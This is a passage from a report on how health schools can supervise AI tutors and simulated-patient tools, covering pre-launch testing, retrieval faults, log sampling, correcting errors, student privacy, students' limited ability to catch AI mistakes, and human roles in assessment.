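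Advance approval can work when a human tutor is already in the conversation. Vanacore and colleagues describe a project on the learning platform Eedi in which Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to students and human tutors reviewed each one before sending it. More than three-quarters of the drafts needed no major revision. A health school could do the same in a staffed help session, but students would lose access to help at night, which is much of an AI tutor's appeal.

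When no staff member is in the conversation, staff have to supervise the tool before, during and after its use by students. This is also the only practical way for an accredited education provider to meet the ACCME's demand for clinician oversight of real-time output.

### Scripts, limits and trial conversations before launch

Staff script a simulated patient by writing out the history, examination findings and test results. TEACHABLE, the platform in the Harvard course, gives the script to a language model, which uses it to answer the student's questions. A script can be as short as 450 words, so a clinician can check it as thoroughly as any written case.

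That check is worth doing even when the source is reliable. In *Creating Online Interactive Case-Based Learning Experiences From Educational Case Reports*, Gao, Gheihman and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn three published case reports into scripts, which they deliberately left unedited. The model omitted three blood results and a brain-wave recording. When doctors later asked for them, the platform replied that it had no such information. Someone comparing the scripts with the reports would probably have noticed the omissions.

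Staff can also limit what a tool discusses. *Exploratory Evaluation of Learning Behaviors Using a ChatGPT-Based Question-Generating Bot* describes a practice-question bot that a junior college in Japan built for occupational therapy students. The bot covers only anatomy, kinesiology and physiology, and students type up to three keywords instead of a free question. With so few possible inputs, staff can try a large share of them before launch. But the bot can also search the web when necessary, so it can use sources that nobody at the college has chosen.

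NeuroBot TA, a tutor for neurology students at Dartmouth's medical school, answers only from course materials such as textbooks, slides and clinical guidelines. According to Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025), this restriction frustrated some students and might push them towards general chatbots with less quality control. Its developers are exploring a tutor that also draws on other sources but marks answers from the course materials as highly reliable. They would need to use this label carefully, because the dermatologists in the citation experiment were much more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one.

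Some functions don't need live generation. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor at a Canadian business school. CourseChat generates its conversations live, but its 435 practice questions, with their hints and explanations, come from a prepared bank. Lecturers can therefore review this material before release, although at CourseChat they had not yet done so.

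Before launch, staff should hold trial conversations with the tool and behave like students, including confused ones. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, recommends testing with incomplete information, conflicting data, patients with several diseases and ambiguous questions, because a model may do well on simple questions and fail on these. For a pharmacology tutor, the trial might include a student who

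- states a wrong dose with confidence and asks the tutor to confirm it;
- asks about a pregnant patient with kidney disease;
- asks "what about the other one?" after ten exchanges on two drugs;
- pastes in what looks like a real patient's record;
- mentions that they can't cope any more.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

NeuroBot TA and CourseChat both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds passages similar in meaning to the student's question and the model uses them to write its answer. Staff control which documents the software searches, and they can update a guideline without retraining the model.

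Giving a model the right text can remove most errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a test in which a model checked 213 prescriptions twice, with and without added drug information. Hallucinations affected 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the information and 10 (4.7%) with it. Eight of those 10 were errors about drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. The test concerned patient care, but the pattern suggests that staff supervising an AI tutor should concentrate on questions that require it to combine several sources.

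Retrieval does not help in every case. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study in which it eliminated hallucinations from answers about the contrast agents used in medical scans. In another study the paper cites, on antibiotics for preventing infection of the heart lining, retrieval left one model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of two others. A school therefore needs to test its own combination of model, documents and questions.

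Shapiro and Lindemann trace poor answers to several faults that need different repairs. The table applies these faults to a pharmacology tutor and adds another, outdated documents, whose content retrieval will reproduce unchanged.

| Fault | Example | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| The software loses track of the topic | After a question about metformin at an eGFR of 26, the student asks "and at 38?", and the software searches for the number alone | Test follow-up questions |
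| No document covers the question | The course notes omit dialysis | Add a source, or have the tool admit the gap |
| The search misses or rejects a useful passage | The notes use "renal impairment" and the student types "bad kidneys" | Test with students' own wording |
| The model misreads the passage | It applies the dose limit for an eGFR of 38 to a patient at 26 | Compare answers with the cited passages |
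| The document is out of date | The tool cites last year's guideline correctly | Give every document a review date and an owner |

AI systems can hallucinate much more often later in a long conversation. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked a retrieval-based clinical system the same question 100 times at each of several conversation lengths. The hallucination rate was 5% when the question came first and 40% when it followed ten earlier exchanges. The study tested this with one question on one system, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. But a school that tested only opening questions would not find this kind of failure.

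### How Harvard supervised TEACHABLE

TEACHABLE does not need to search for passages, because its scripts are short enough to give to the model directly. For the Harvard course, the platform's team and the course director prepared seven cases, and a second neurologist reviewed them. After questioning each patient, students wrote three or four short answers. The model scored these for practice, using a rubric from the neurology faculty, and students could revise and resubmit. Faculty spent their time preparing cases and reviewing feedback instead of grading.

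While the course ran, the director read samples of the AI's feedback, looking for inaccurate, misleading or unsafe comments, and found no major problems. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that one person did this check, without a scoring rubric and without going through all the feedback line by line. They don't report how many comments the director read, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

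*Teaching with TEACHABLE* (Gheihman, 2026) reports the results of three separate tests that measured how accurately the simulated patients answered. In one, described in *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025), four trainee anaesthetists questioned the model about five surgical cases.

| Test | Answers judged appropriate | Inappropriate answers |
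|---|---|---|
| Five neurology cases, reported by Gheihman | 856 of 857 (99.9%) | One |
| Five surgical cases, Trewren and colleagues | 543 of 547 (99.3%) | Four refusals to give information that was in the script |
| Three published case reports, Gao and colleagues | 206 of 210 (98.1%) | Four results missing from the unedited scripts |

The model also invented unscripted details in 79 of the 547 surgical answers and 26 of the 210 answers about published cases. The reviewers judged all of these details medically plausible, and Trewren and colleagues had told the model to fill gaps in the script when this didn't affect the central issues. One simulated patient reported taking 30 units of long-acting insulin at night, a dose that was not in the script. Such details make practice conversations more natural, but another student might hear a different dose.

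These rates are per answer, and Harvard students asked about 19 questions per case. If errors occurred at random in one of every 857 answers, about 2% of cases would contain an error, or roughly 27 of the 1,236 that students completed. At four in 547, about 13% would. Qualified doctors asked the questions in the surgical and published-case tests, and they probably ask clearer questions than second-year students.

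The AI's feedback needs to be checked separately, because a good script does not guarantee good comments. *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026) found no medical inaccuracies in TEACHABLE's feedback on 20 conversations. Feedback did less well in a different test of virtual patients, where Cook (2025) reported faults including factual inaccuracies (22%), excessive praise (23%) and failure to mention important strengths or weaknesses (23%). Ratings were also hard to reproduce, mainly because the models' performance varied. TEACHABLE gives its model the key points that faculty want students to find in each case, which may explain part of the difference.

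### Tools in pharmacy, nursing and dietetics

Aston University's pharmacy school uses SimConverse, a commercial platform, to prepare students for placements. Staff launched 59 scenarios in 2023–24 after consulting the organisations that host placements about the content (Council of Deans of Health, 2026). A community pharmacist can judge better than most lecturers whether a scenario resembles real work. Students' scores rose by 46.9% on average between attempts, but students can also raise a score by learning what the software gives marks for. Aston's medical and nursing programmes now use the platform too, but the university does not report how often the software's replies or feedback were wrong.

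At the University of Roehampton, nursing students practised on simulated patients at home and then joined an online debrief led by a member of staff. A debrief lets staff correct misunderstandings without waiting for a student to report them. Lecturers could also follow each student's progress and support those who were struggling.

Dartmouth's other tool, AI Patient Actor, has no ready-made cases, and educators write their own cases and marking rubrics, according to Dartmouth's *AI Patient Actor Platform*. Each school therefore has to arrange its own peer review. The platform works in 52 languages, but a school should probably switch on only those its reviewers can read.

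Dartmouth's sample conversation shows how easily a reviewer could miss an omission in the AI's feedback. The X-ray report suggests a small pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, but the student tells the patient there is fluid in the lung. The AI's comments praise the diagnosis of pneumonia and don't mention this error. Every comment may be fair, so a reviewer would have to read the conversation as well as the feedback to notice the omission.

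Tools like these have spread faster than tests of them. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* (Zhong, Cao and Zhou, 2026) reviews 42 studies on ear, nose and throat teaching. Of these, 33 tested how well models performed and only three tested a teaching intervention. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports supervised use.

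### While students are using the tool

Students can easily ignore a warning that AI makes mistakes when it appears on every screen. A specific message, such as "the course materials do not cover this", gives the student a reason to look elsewhere. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning*, Thesen (2026) recommends telling students clearly what the tool can't do. CourseChat shows the passages it used and a score for how well each one matches the question. Its interface makes clear that this score is not the probability that the answer is right.

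Students also need a quick way to flag an answer. One click should send the whole conversation to a named person, who replies to the student by a stated deadline. Staff should not treat a lack of flags as proof that the answers are accurate, because students can flag only the errors they notice.

Some questions should go to a person even if the AI tutor's answer looks fine. The tutor could refer a question to staff when it finds no relevant source, when the student disputes an answer twice, or when the question is about a real patient. If the student is on placement, the tutor should send them to the clinical supervisor at once, because a lecturer's reply the next morning may come too late.

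Someone must also be able to switch the tool off, and that person must be available when students use it. Use of NeuroBot TA surged before exams, and much of it was outside working hours. A tutor that starts giving wrong doses the night before an exam could mislead much of the class before the course director can act. A school could allow its IT duty desk to disable the tool after one credible report of a dangerous answer. It helps if the desk can disable a single case or topic, and if students have an alternative, such as the prepared questions.

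### When a student discloses distress

Students sometimes tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and some tools encourage this. *Artificial intelligence based personalized student feedback system* describes Sisu Athwala, a Sri Lankan feedback platform that also gives advice on stress management.

When a student makes a disclosure, the tool should leave the exercise, give the contact details of a crisis line and the student support service, and encourage the student to contact a person now. It should also tell the student whether anyone at the school will see the message, because a student who wrongly believes that a lecturer is reading may wait for the lecturer to help.

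Simulated patients make students' disclosures about themselves harder to detect. A student practising a psychiatric interview should ask the patient about suicide, so a filter that reacts to the word would repeatedly interrupt appropriate questions. A student's own disclosure may be much less explicit, such as "sorry, this isn't part of the case, but I feel like that too". Staff should include both kinds of message in the trial conversations.

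Weekly log review is too slow for a student in danger, so a school may want automatic alerts. These produce many false alarms when students rarely disclose that they are in danger. Suppose 20 of 20,000 conversations contain such a disclosure, and the software detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the other conversations. Staff would receive 18 real alerts and about 200 false ones. That is manageable over a year if someone trained is on call. If nobody is, the school should not imply that it monitors conversations for safety.

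Alerts should go to student support, not the course director. Health students may worry that admitting to depression will raise doubts about their fitness to practise, and they are less likely to write honestly if the person who grades them will find out.

### What a clean sample of conversations proves

After students have used the tool, staff can read a sample of the logs. Suppose an AI tutor holds 20,000 conversations in a year, and staff read 300 chosen at random without finding a serious error. There could still be many in the rest. If a proportion *p* of all conversations contained a serious error, the chance of a clean sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

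(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 1%, which would be about 200 of the 20,000 conversations. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations read gives nearly the same upper limit, a shortcut called the rule of three.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Staff draw the 300 at random from the full list. Reading one week's conversations, or only those that students agree to share, would not do.
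- They decide what counts as a serious error before they start.
- They recognise every serious error they read. If they catch only 70%, the upper limit rises to about 1.4%, or about 280 conversations.
- The result applies only to the period sampled. A new model or a new set of documents could change the rate.

By the same reasoning, the smaller test of TEACHABLE's feedback, which found no inaccuracies in 20 conversations, is compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. Trewren and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often something happens when it never happened in the test. Their 547 answers also came from only five cases, so they are weaker evidence than 547 answers from different conversations.

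At five minutes per conversation, reading 300 takes 25 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would mean reading about 3,000 conversations over 250 hours, which few departments could spare. Staff can find more errors in the same time by also reading the conversations most likely to contain them, such as those that mention doses, run past ten exchanges or contain a flag. They should count these separately, because including them would overstate the overall error rate.

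Reviewers should also look at what students ask for. *From automation to augmentation* contrasts a student who asks what standard deviation means with one who asks for the answer to question 4. Both may get a correct reply, so a reviewer who checked only accuracy would pass both conversations, even though only the first student is likely to learn from the reply.

### Correcting what students were told

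If reviewers find one serious error in a random sample of 300, the best estimate is that about 67 of the 20,000 conversations contain one. Correcting only the student in the sampled conversation would leave most of the other affected students misinformed.

Suppose the tutor told a student to halve the metformin dose for a patient with an eGFR of 26, who should stop taking the drug. Staff should search all the logs for questions about metformin and kidney function and read the replies. Each student who received the wrong advice should get a message that quotes it, gives the correct advice and links to the source. A notice to the whole class is also sensible, because students share answers. If any of them are on placement, staff should send the correction the same day and tell their supervisors.

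Staff then need to find the cause. If the search missed the right passage, rewording or reorganising the document could solve the problem, while rewriting the tutor's instructions may do little.

### Reading logs without discouraging students

Reviewing logs conflicts with students' privacy because their conversations with a tutor show what they don't know. Harvard students valued practising where little was at stake. If students think a lecturer is reading every clumsy question, they may stop asking or use a private chatbot that the school can't supervise.

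Logs can also contain sensitive information about students' health, or about patients if students type in their details, as some did in the French placement survey. Under European data protection law, logs that can be linked to a student are personal data. The school needs a legal basis for keeping them, must tell students what it collects and why, and may not keep identifiable logs longer than necessary.

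Some universities run the tools on their own computers. *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education* describes EduBot, a tutor whose data never left the universities' servers. This protects students from outside companies, but a lecturer who later marks their work could still read the logs.

The University of Plymouth is developing virtual patients for dietetics that will let students download a transcript and decide whether to show it to a peer or tutor. This suits individual feedback and leaves students in control of what they share. Sharing transcripts can't replace reviewing the logs, though, because students will probably share conversations that went well or seemed odd, and overlook those where the virtual patient gave a wrong but plausible answer.

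Replacing students' names with codes in all logs is better than removing the names entirely, because it protects students and still allows corrections to be sent to them. Reviewers see only the codes. Someone outside the teaching team keeps the list that links codes to names and uses it only to send corrections or respond to a risk of harm. Reviewers should not grade the students whose conversations they read, though this may be difficult in a small department. Codes don't hide what students write about themselves, so the software should remove names and contact details from the text where it can.

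Before the first conversation, the school should tell students in a few sentences who reads the logs, why, and how long it keeps them. It should also promise not to use practice conversations for grades or discipline, and list any exceptions, such as a threat to someone's safety.

### Testing again when the model changes

A developer can replace the language model behind a tutor without changing anything that students see. The published tests of TEACHABLE's surgical and case-report patients used GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about how the platform would perform with another model. Gao and colleagues therefore call for monitoring over time.

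A newer or larger model is not always better. Shapiro and Lindemann tested a possible replacement for CourseChat's model. It handled some corrections better but introduced new factual errors and lost track of conversations in new ways, so they kept the old model. An average score could have hidden these problems, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

A school can prepare for updates by keeping a fixed set of test conversations with agreed answers. The set should include the trial conversations from before launch and every serious error found since. Staff run it whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change, then compare the results question by question.

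Each test needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A fault that appears in 5% of replies, the rate Jung and colleagues found when testing without earlier exchanges, has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software can repeat the tests and compare the replies with the agreed answers, so specialists need to read only those that differ. Ten runs are probably enough for most questions, but questions about doses and emergencies should have more.

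All of this depends on the school knowing when the model has changed. A school that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, as EduBot's universities did, decides when to update it. A school that buys a tutor should ask for a contract that fixes the model version for the term, or at least requires notice of any change. If the developer refuses, the school can run a short version of the test set every week. It should also run this test before exams, whatever the developer agrees to.

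## Whether students can be relied on to check AI output

Even when staff supervise an AI tutor closely, students are the first to read its wrong answers. Many policies therefore tell students to verify whatever AI gives them, and some hold students responsible for errors they miss. When a student uses a private chatbot at home, this instruction is often the only safeguard the school has.

Asking students to check AI output is reasonable, because they will have to do it as clinicians and looking up a doubtful claim is a good way to learn. But a school that relies on students to stop errors assumes that they can find them.

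### Why checking is hardest for learners

To catch an error in an AI tool's explanation, a student has to suspect that something is wrong, know which source to check, and understand that source well enough to see that it contradicts the explanation. Each step takes knowledge of the subject, which the student is using the tool to gain.

Students can check simple facts more easily than clinical reasoning. If a chatbot gives a maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a first-year student can compare it with a national drug reference in a minute. But if the student asks why a patient with lung cancer has low blood sodium, the chatbot might blame dehydration and suggest intravenous salt solution. A student who looked this up would confirm that dehydration can occur with low sodium and that doctors treat it with salt solution. This patient, however, shows no sign of dehydration. The more likely cause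 is a hormone disturbance that makes the body retain water, and salt solution can then lower the sodium further. A student who needed to ask about the cause would not know this and so could miss the error.

Errors of this second kind may be common. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study that linked more than 64% of the hallucinations it identified to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, though the review warns against generalising from a single study.

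Students can ignore a chatbot's answer to a practice question and may have time to look it up, so the main obstacle to checking it is a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of authority or time. For most of what they are still learning, telling them to "verify everything" therefore provides oversight in name only.

Telling students to check AI output is also inefficient when the material is fixed. A lecturer might spend ten minutes checking an AI-written handout. If 150 students each spend ten minutes checking it instead, they use a total of 25 hours, and each is less likely than the lecturer to find an error. Schools have a better excuse for relying on students to check an AI tutor's replies, but students are no better at checking those.

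### How students do when the AI is wrong

Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, showed 148 final-year medical students GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios, five of which were wrong, and asked them to judge each answer's accuracy. Students identified the errors with 56% accuracy, according to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*. Guessing would give about 50%, since half of the answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

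Less experienced students can do worse with faulty AI help than with none. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 novice medical students 25 case-based multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing examination. The students were randomly assigned to work alone, with correct AI explanations, or with wrong explanations that sounded authoritative. The wrong explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. The researchers planted the errors, so the trial does not show how often students would encounter them in ordinary study.

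A radiography experiment allows a rough comparison by experience. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first interpreted images on their own and then saw feedback from an image-reading AI, which was not generative. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 among all participants, including students. When it was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points for both. As with the dermatologists, a higher average score therefore does not prove that students are catching the AI's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

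*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, by contrast, reports a trial in which students helped by a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than both unaided students and the model alone. To beat the model, the students must have rejected some of its wrong answers or asked questions that led it to better ones. This is a good reason not to treat all students as passive. However, the trial covered only one specialty, and a student who can improve a list of possible joint diseases may still accept a wrong drug dose.

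These studies used different tasks, so their figures can't be combined into a detection rate for each year of training. The 56% figure for final-year students is still a reason to doubt policies that expect first-year students to verify everything.

### Whether warnings and instruction help

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey of Saudi health students, found that 75% acknowledged that language models may give wrong information and 72% said they would not trust them blindly. These answers measure attitudes, though, and a student who distrusts chatbots in general may still believe a chatbot's explanation of heart failure.

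Reminding students that AI can be wrong seems to do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After each student chose one, the software showed an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, and let the student switch. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

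These students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people usually give advice in experiments of this type. This does not show that they were better overseers than the students in Teng's trial, because the researchers had made both diagnoses plausible, and a student who kept their first choice had not necessarily caught an error. Schools need to know whether students reject advice more often when it is wrong, and this trial did not test that.

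The evidence on longer instruction is mixed. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary, discusses Teng's results alongside a study by Xin and colleagues. In that study, students who engaged more with AI assistance later had higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy scored better on critical thinking. These links may only reflect keen students doing well on all three measures, and a critical thinking score does not measure how well students catch AI errors. Qualified doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when given flawed advice, even after a 20-hour AI course.

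Much of the instruction may also be the wrong kind. According to *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*, schools rarely teach students to compare AI output with clinical guidelines or original research, and most teaching remains conceptual or lecture-based. A lecture on how language models work would not help a student notice that the patient with low sodium isn't dehydrated, but more teaching on low sodium might.

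### Students write the cases and teachers correct them

A medical school in Dubai had students use AI but left the final check to teachers. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* (Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week first-year course on enzymes and metabolism with 81 students. Groups of four students wrote short patient cases with free chatbots such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. Two groups presented their cases at each of ten tutorials, so each student would have presented about once.

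The groups followed a set procedure, first giving the chatbot the learning objectives and a biochemical detail to build the case around, such as a pathway's rate-limiting step. Then they asked for a patient's history, laboratory results to interpret, and questions with brief explanations. They also told it to leave out treatment, which kept the cases to first-year biochemistry and removed the most dangerous type of error. Each group revised its draft, and teachers checked that the facts were right, that the case fit the objectives and that it contained no treatment advice.

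In one case, a character called Henry meets a bear. Students had to trace how fear releases adrenaline and glucagon, how these hormones break down glycogen (the body's stored sugar), and why blood sugar briefly rises. In another, a tired patient with type 2 diabetes has normal muscle glycogen, and students had to suggest what else could explain the fatigue.

A tutorial lasted about two hours. The presenters put questions to the class, and students had to choose an option and justify it with a mechanism. The teacher named misconceptions and corrected them on the spot. For instance, a group might make the plausible mistake of writing that glucagon breaks down glycogen in Henry's leg muscles, when it acts mainly on the liver and muscle has almost no receptors for it. A teacher can correct this in a sentence, and everyone in the room hears why it is wrong.

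Sixty of the 81 students completed a questionnaire after receiving their grades, and the researchers held three focus groups with high, average and below-average achievers. Students felt that the cases helped them understand biochemistry, see its clinical relevance and work with one another, though many had been apprehensive at first. Students also worried about accuracy, which varied between chatbots, and the researchers concluded that students need to learn how to verify output.

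Banerjee and colleagues measured opinions and grades, so their evidence that the arrangement prevented errors comes largely from students' reports. In a focus group, students can describe mistakes that they or the teacher noticed, but not those that everyone missed. Counting the errors in each draft before and after the teacher corrected it would have been more informative, and would also have shown how many the students found first.

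The grades are only suggestive. More students reached the higher grade bands than in a 2019 class of 79, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically and call it exploratory. Both classes had the same teachers, syllabus and type of examination, and the 2019 class discussed teacher-written versions of the same scenarios. However, the chatbots only became available in late 2022 and 2023, so several years and a pandemic separated the classes. The later students could also have used chatbots to revise for the examination.

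The course is still a good way to organise checks. It produced about 20 presentations in a term, few enough for teachers to check properly. Students practised questioning AI output, but the class did not depend on them to find every error.

### Exercises that make students check

The simplest exercise is to have students write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* provides some of the best evidence for this, though it predates chatbots. It reports a trial in which 156 medical students assessed a simulated patient. The right diagnosis was reached by 92% of students who received no diagnosis beforehand, but by only 27% of those who first heard a wrong one. Of the students who heard the wrong diagnosis, 60% repeated it. A student who reads a chatbot's diagnosis before examining the case is in much the same position.

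Having students record their own answer before they see the AI's only partly protects them from its errors. Students in the radiography experiment did this, and the AI's feedback still misled them. It can also make people less willing to change a wrong answer when the AI is right. Its most reliable benefit may be for teaching, because a written first answer lets the lecturer see what the student thought and what changed their mind.

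Another exercise asks students to justify every item on an AI's list of diagnoses. For example, a tall man of 24 has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, no fever, and faint breath sounds on the right. A chatbot suggests pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, a heart attack and a panic attack. For each one, the student writes down what supports it, what argues against it and which test would confirm it or rule it out. The student then asks which diagnosis best explains each finding, because someone who only works down the list might miss a diagnosis that isn't on it. None of the four explains faint breath sounds on one side without a fever well, which should lead the student to the missing diagnosis, a collapsed lung.

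Students can also compare two plans for the same patient. If one plan treats a gout attack with ibuprofen and the other with a short course of prednisolone, the student has to ask why they differ. If the patient has severe kidney disease, ibuprofen may damage the kidneys further. Comparing plans helps because a novice has little reason to doubt any part of a single fluent plan, and a difference between two plans shows exactly what to look up. It is better if a teacher writes or alters one of them, because two plans from the same model may contain the same error.

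The evidence for having students justify lists and compare plans is indirect. Both exercises make students look for evidence against an answer, but showing that the habit lasts would require a trial with new faulty AI output.

Teachers can prepare best when they choose the AI output themselves. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise in which medical students critique ten ChatGPT answers during their first month, before any formal teaching on genetic diseases. Students compare their critiques in small groups, and teachers comment on the references each student cites. If students had written their own questions, teachers would have had more than 150 different sets of answers and could not have anticipated the faults. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attend a lecture on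 AI's limitations, then practice diagnosis in a web application containing a chatbot.

A lecturer can also count how many of the known errors each student finds, then repeat the count later in the year with new errors to see whether students are improving.

### What the AAMC competencies expect

The share of American and Canadian medical schools that include AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to the AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. That project sets national expectations for medical school, residency (specialist training after graduation) and continuing education, and its final report is due in autumn 2026. It aims for learners at all three stages to understand core AI concepts and the ethical, legal and professional implications, and to be able to use and evaluate AI tools with colleagues. The AAMC also recommends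 that curricula teach students to critically assess AI's accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness.

Schools should not rely on students to check AI output just because their course is based on these competencies. The competencies belong to the AAMC's *New and Emerging Areas in Medicine Competency Series*, which is meant for planning curricula and for formative assessment, not for high-stakes assessment or accreditation. A graduate of such a course may therefore not have passed any test of finding errors.

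A separate proposal, *The New Gravity*, gives a more concrete idea of how expectations could rise with training:

| Stage | Checking AI | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school | Recognise hallucinations, automation bias and amplified bias; build regular checking habits | Use AI-assisted reasoning under supervision on placements |
| Residency | Judge the evidence that a tool works; notice when its performance declines locally | Use triage, documentation and decision-support tools under supervision |
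| Continuing education | Read developers' descriptions of their models and studies that follow AI reporting standards | Help choose tools and introduce them safely |

The proposal keeps both students and residents under supervision, which fits the evidence on error detection. It also suggests assessing learners by watching them use AI and having them document when they override it, which would reveal more than a written test on what automation bias means.

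*What and when* covers medical school in more detail. It sets out seven competencies and 37 learning objectives, which experts agreed on over repeated rounds of consultation, and suggests which year of study each objective belongs in. The researchers chose the years themselves, so the timing carries less authority than the objectives.

### Which checks to leave to students, and when

Students can reasonably judge whether an answer suits their purpose before they can judge whether it is correct. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI. The students reported stepping in 172 times, 74.4% of them because the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too general or too complicated. They had seen an error in only 16.9% of the cases (about 29). Errors that students missed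 would not appear in the journals, and software engineering differs from medicine. But a nursing student can probably also tell that an explanation is too advanced or answers a different question.

For other checks, the right time to rely on students depends on the topic as well as their year of study. A third-year student may be competent to check AI output on heart failure but still be a novice in childhood cancer.

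| Question to check | When to leave it to students | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer fit my question and level? | From the start | Make the learning objectives clear |
| Does the cited source exist and support the claim? | After supervised practice in searching | Help with sources students can't yet interpret |
| Does a dose or threshold match the official source? | Once students know which source to use | Name the source and give access to it |
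| Does the reasoning hold for this patient? | After they have studied the topic and caught planted errors in it | Discuss the case in class until then |
| Is something important missing? | Late in training, in familiar topics only | Review the material themselves |
| Can I act on this with a real patient? | Never alone | The clinical supervisor decides |

A policy based on this table would replace "verify all AI output" with instructions students can follow, such as "look up every dose in the national drug reference" and "bring any AI explanation you rely on to the tutorial".

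Students can also catch errors as a group, even when each is a poor checker. Suppose 150 students read a faulty handout, and each has a 2% chance of noticing the error and reporting it. If they notice errors independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The true figure is probably lower, because classmates tend to have the same knowledge gaps. On average, only three would report the error, so staff would still have to correct it for everyone else. If an AI tutor gives the same error to only one student, the chance of a report is 2%.

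## Where a person must decide on feedback, grades and progression

Students often miss errors in an AI tutor's explanations, and they are no better placed to spot errors in its assessment of their own work. A student who wrote a vague treatment plan may not know whether it deserved three marks out of five or all five. Schools therefore have to decide how much assessment to leave to software, and they can choose from four basic arrangements.

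| Arrangement | Example | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student sees the AI's comments | Feedback after a practice interview | It stays unless the student notices |
| A teacher checks the AI's comments | A lecturer edits a draft before sending it | The lecturer can correct it first |
| A teacher confirms the AI's scores | Proposed marks for short written answers | The teacher can change the mark |
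| The AI's scores stand unless challenged | Marks that go straight to students | It stays unless a student appeals or an audit finds it |

If a teacher must confirm each score, no mark becomes final without human action, as it can when scores stand unless challenged. In practice, confirmation is no better a safeguard if the teacher clicks "accept all" on 200 answers. The Greek experiment suggests that teachers are also more willing to let an unfair mark stand if they think an AI gave it.

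### When a practice score enters the student's record

Suppose a nursing student practises on a simulated patient and scores 58 out of 100, partly because the speech recognition misheard two of her questions. If only she sees the score, she tries again and gets 71. The next term, the school shows practice scores to personal tutors, who offer help to anyone below 60, so the error takes up an hour of her time and a tutor's. In spring, a committee deciding who is ready for placement reads all the scores, including the 58, which now counts against her although nobody has checked it.

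In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Professions Education assessment* (Guide No. 178 from the medical education association AMEE), Masters, MacNeil and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI fits best in low-stakes, formative assessment for now. They also recommend programmatic assessment, in which a school collects many small assessments over time and reviews them together to judge a student's competence. In such a programme, a formative score from AI may end up counting towards that judgement without anyone planning it.

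Averaging many scores helps if the AI's errors are random. If a single score is typically off by 5 marks, the average of 25 scores is typically off by only 1 (5 ÷ √25). But if the software mishears a student's accent and takes off 3 marks each time, the average of 25 scores is still 3 marks too low.

Before the first practice session, a school should decide who can see the scores and whether they can ever count towards progression. If it later wants to change how the scores are used, it is fairer to collect new ones under the new rules. In the EU, starting to use scores for progression could also move the tool into the high-risk class.

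### What teachers correct in AI-drafted comments

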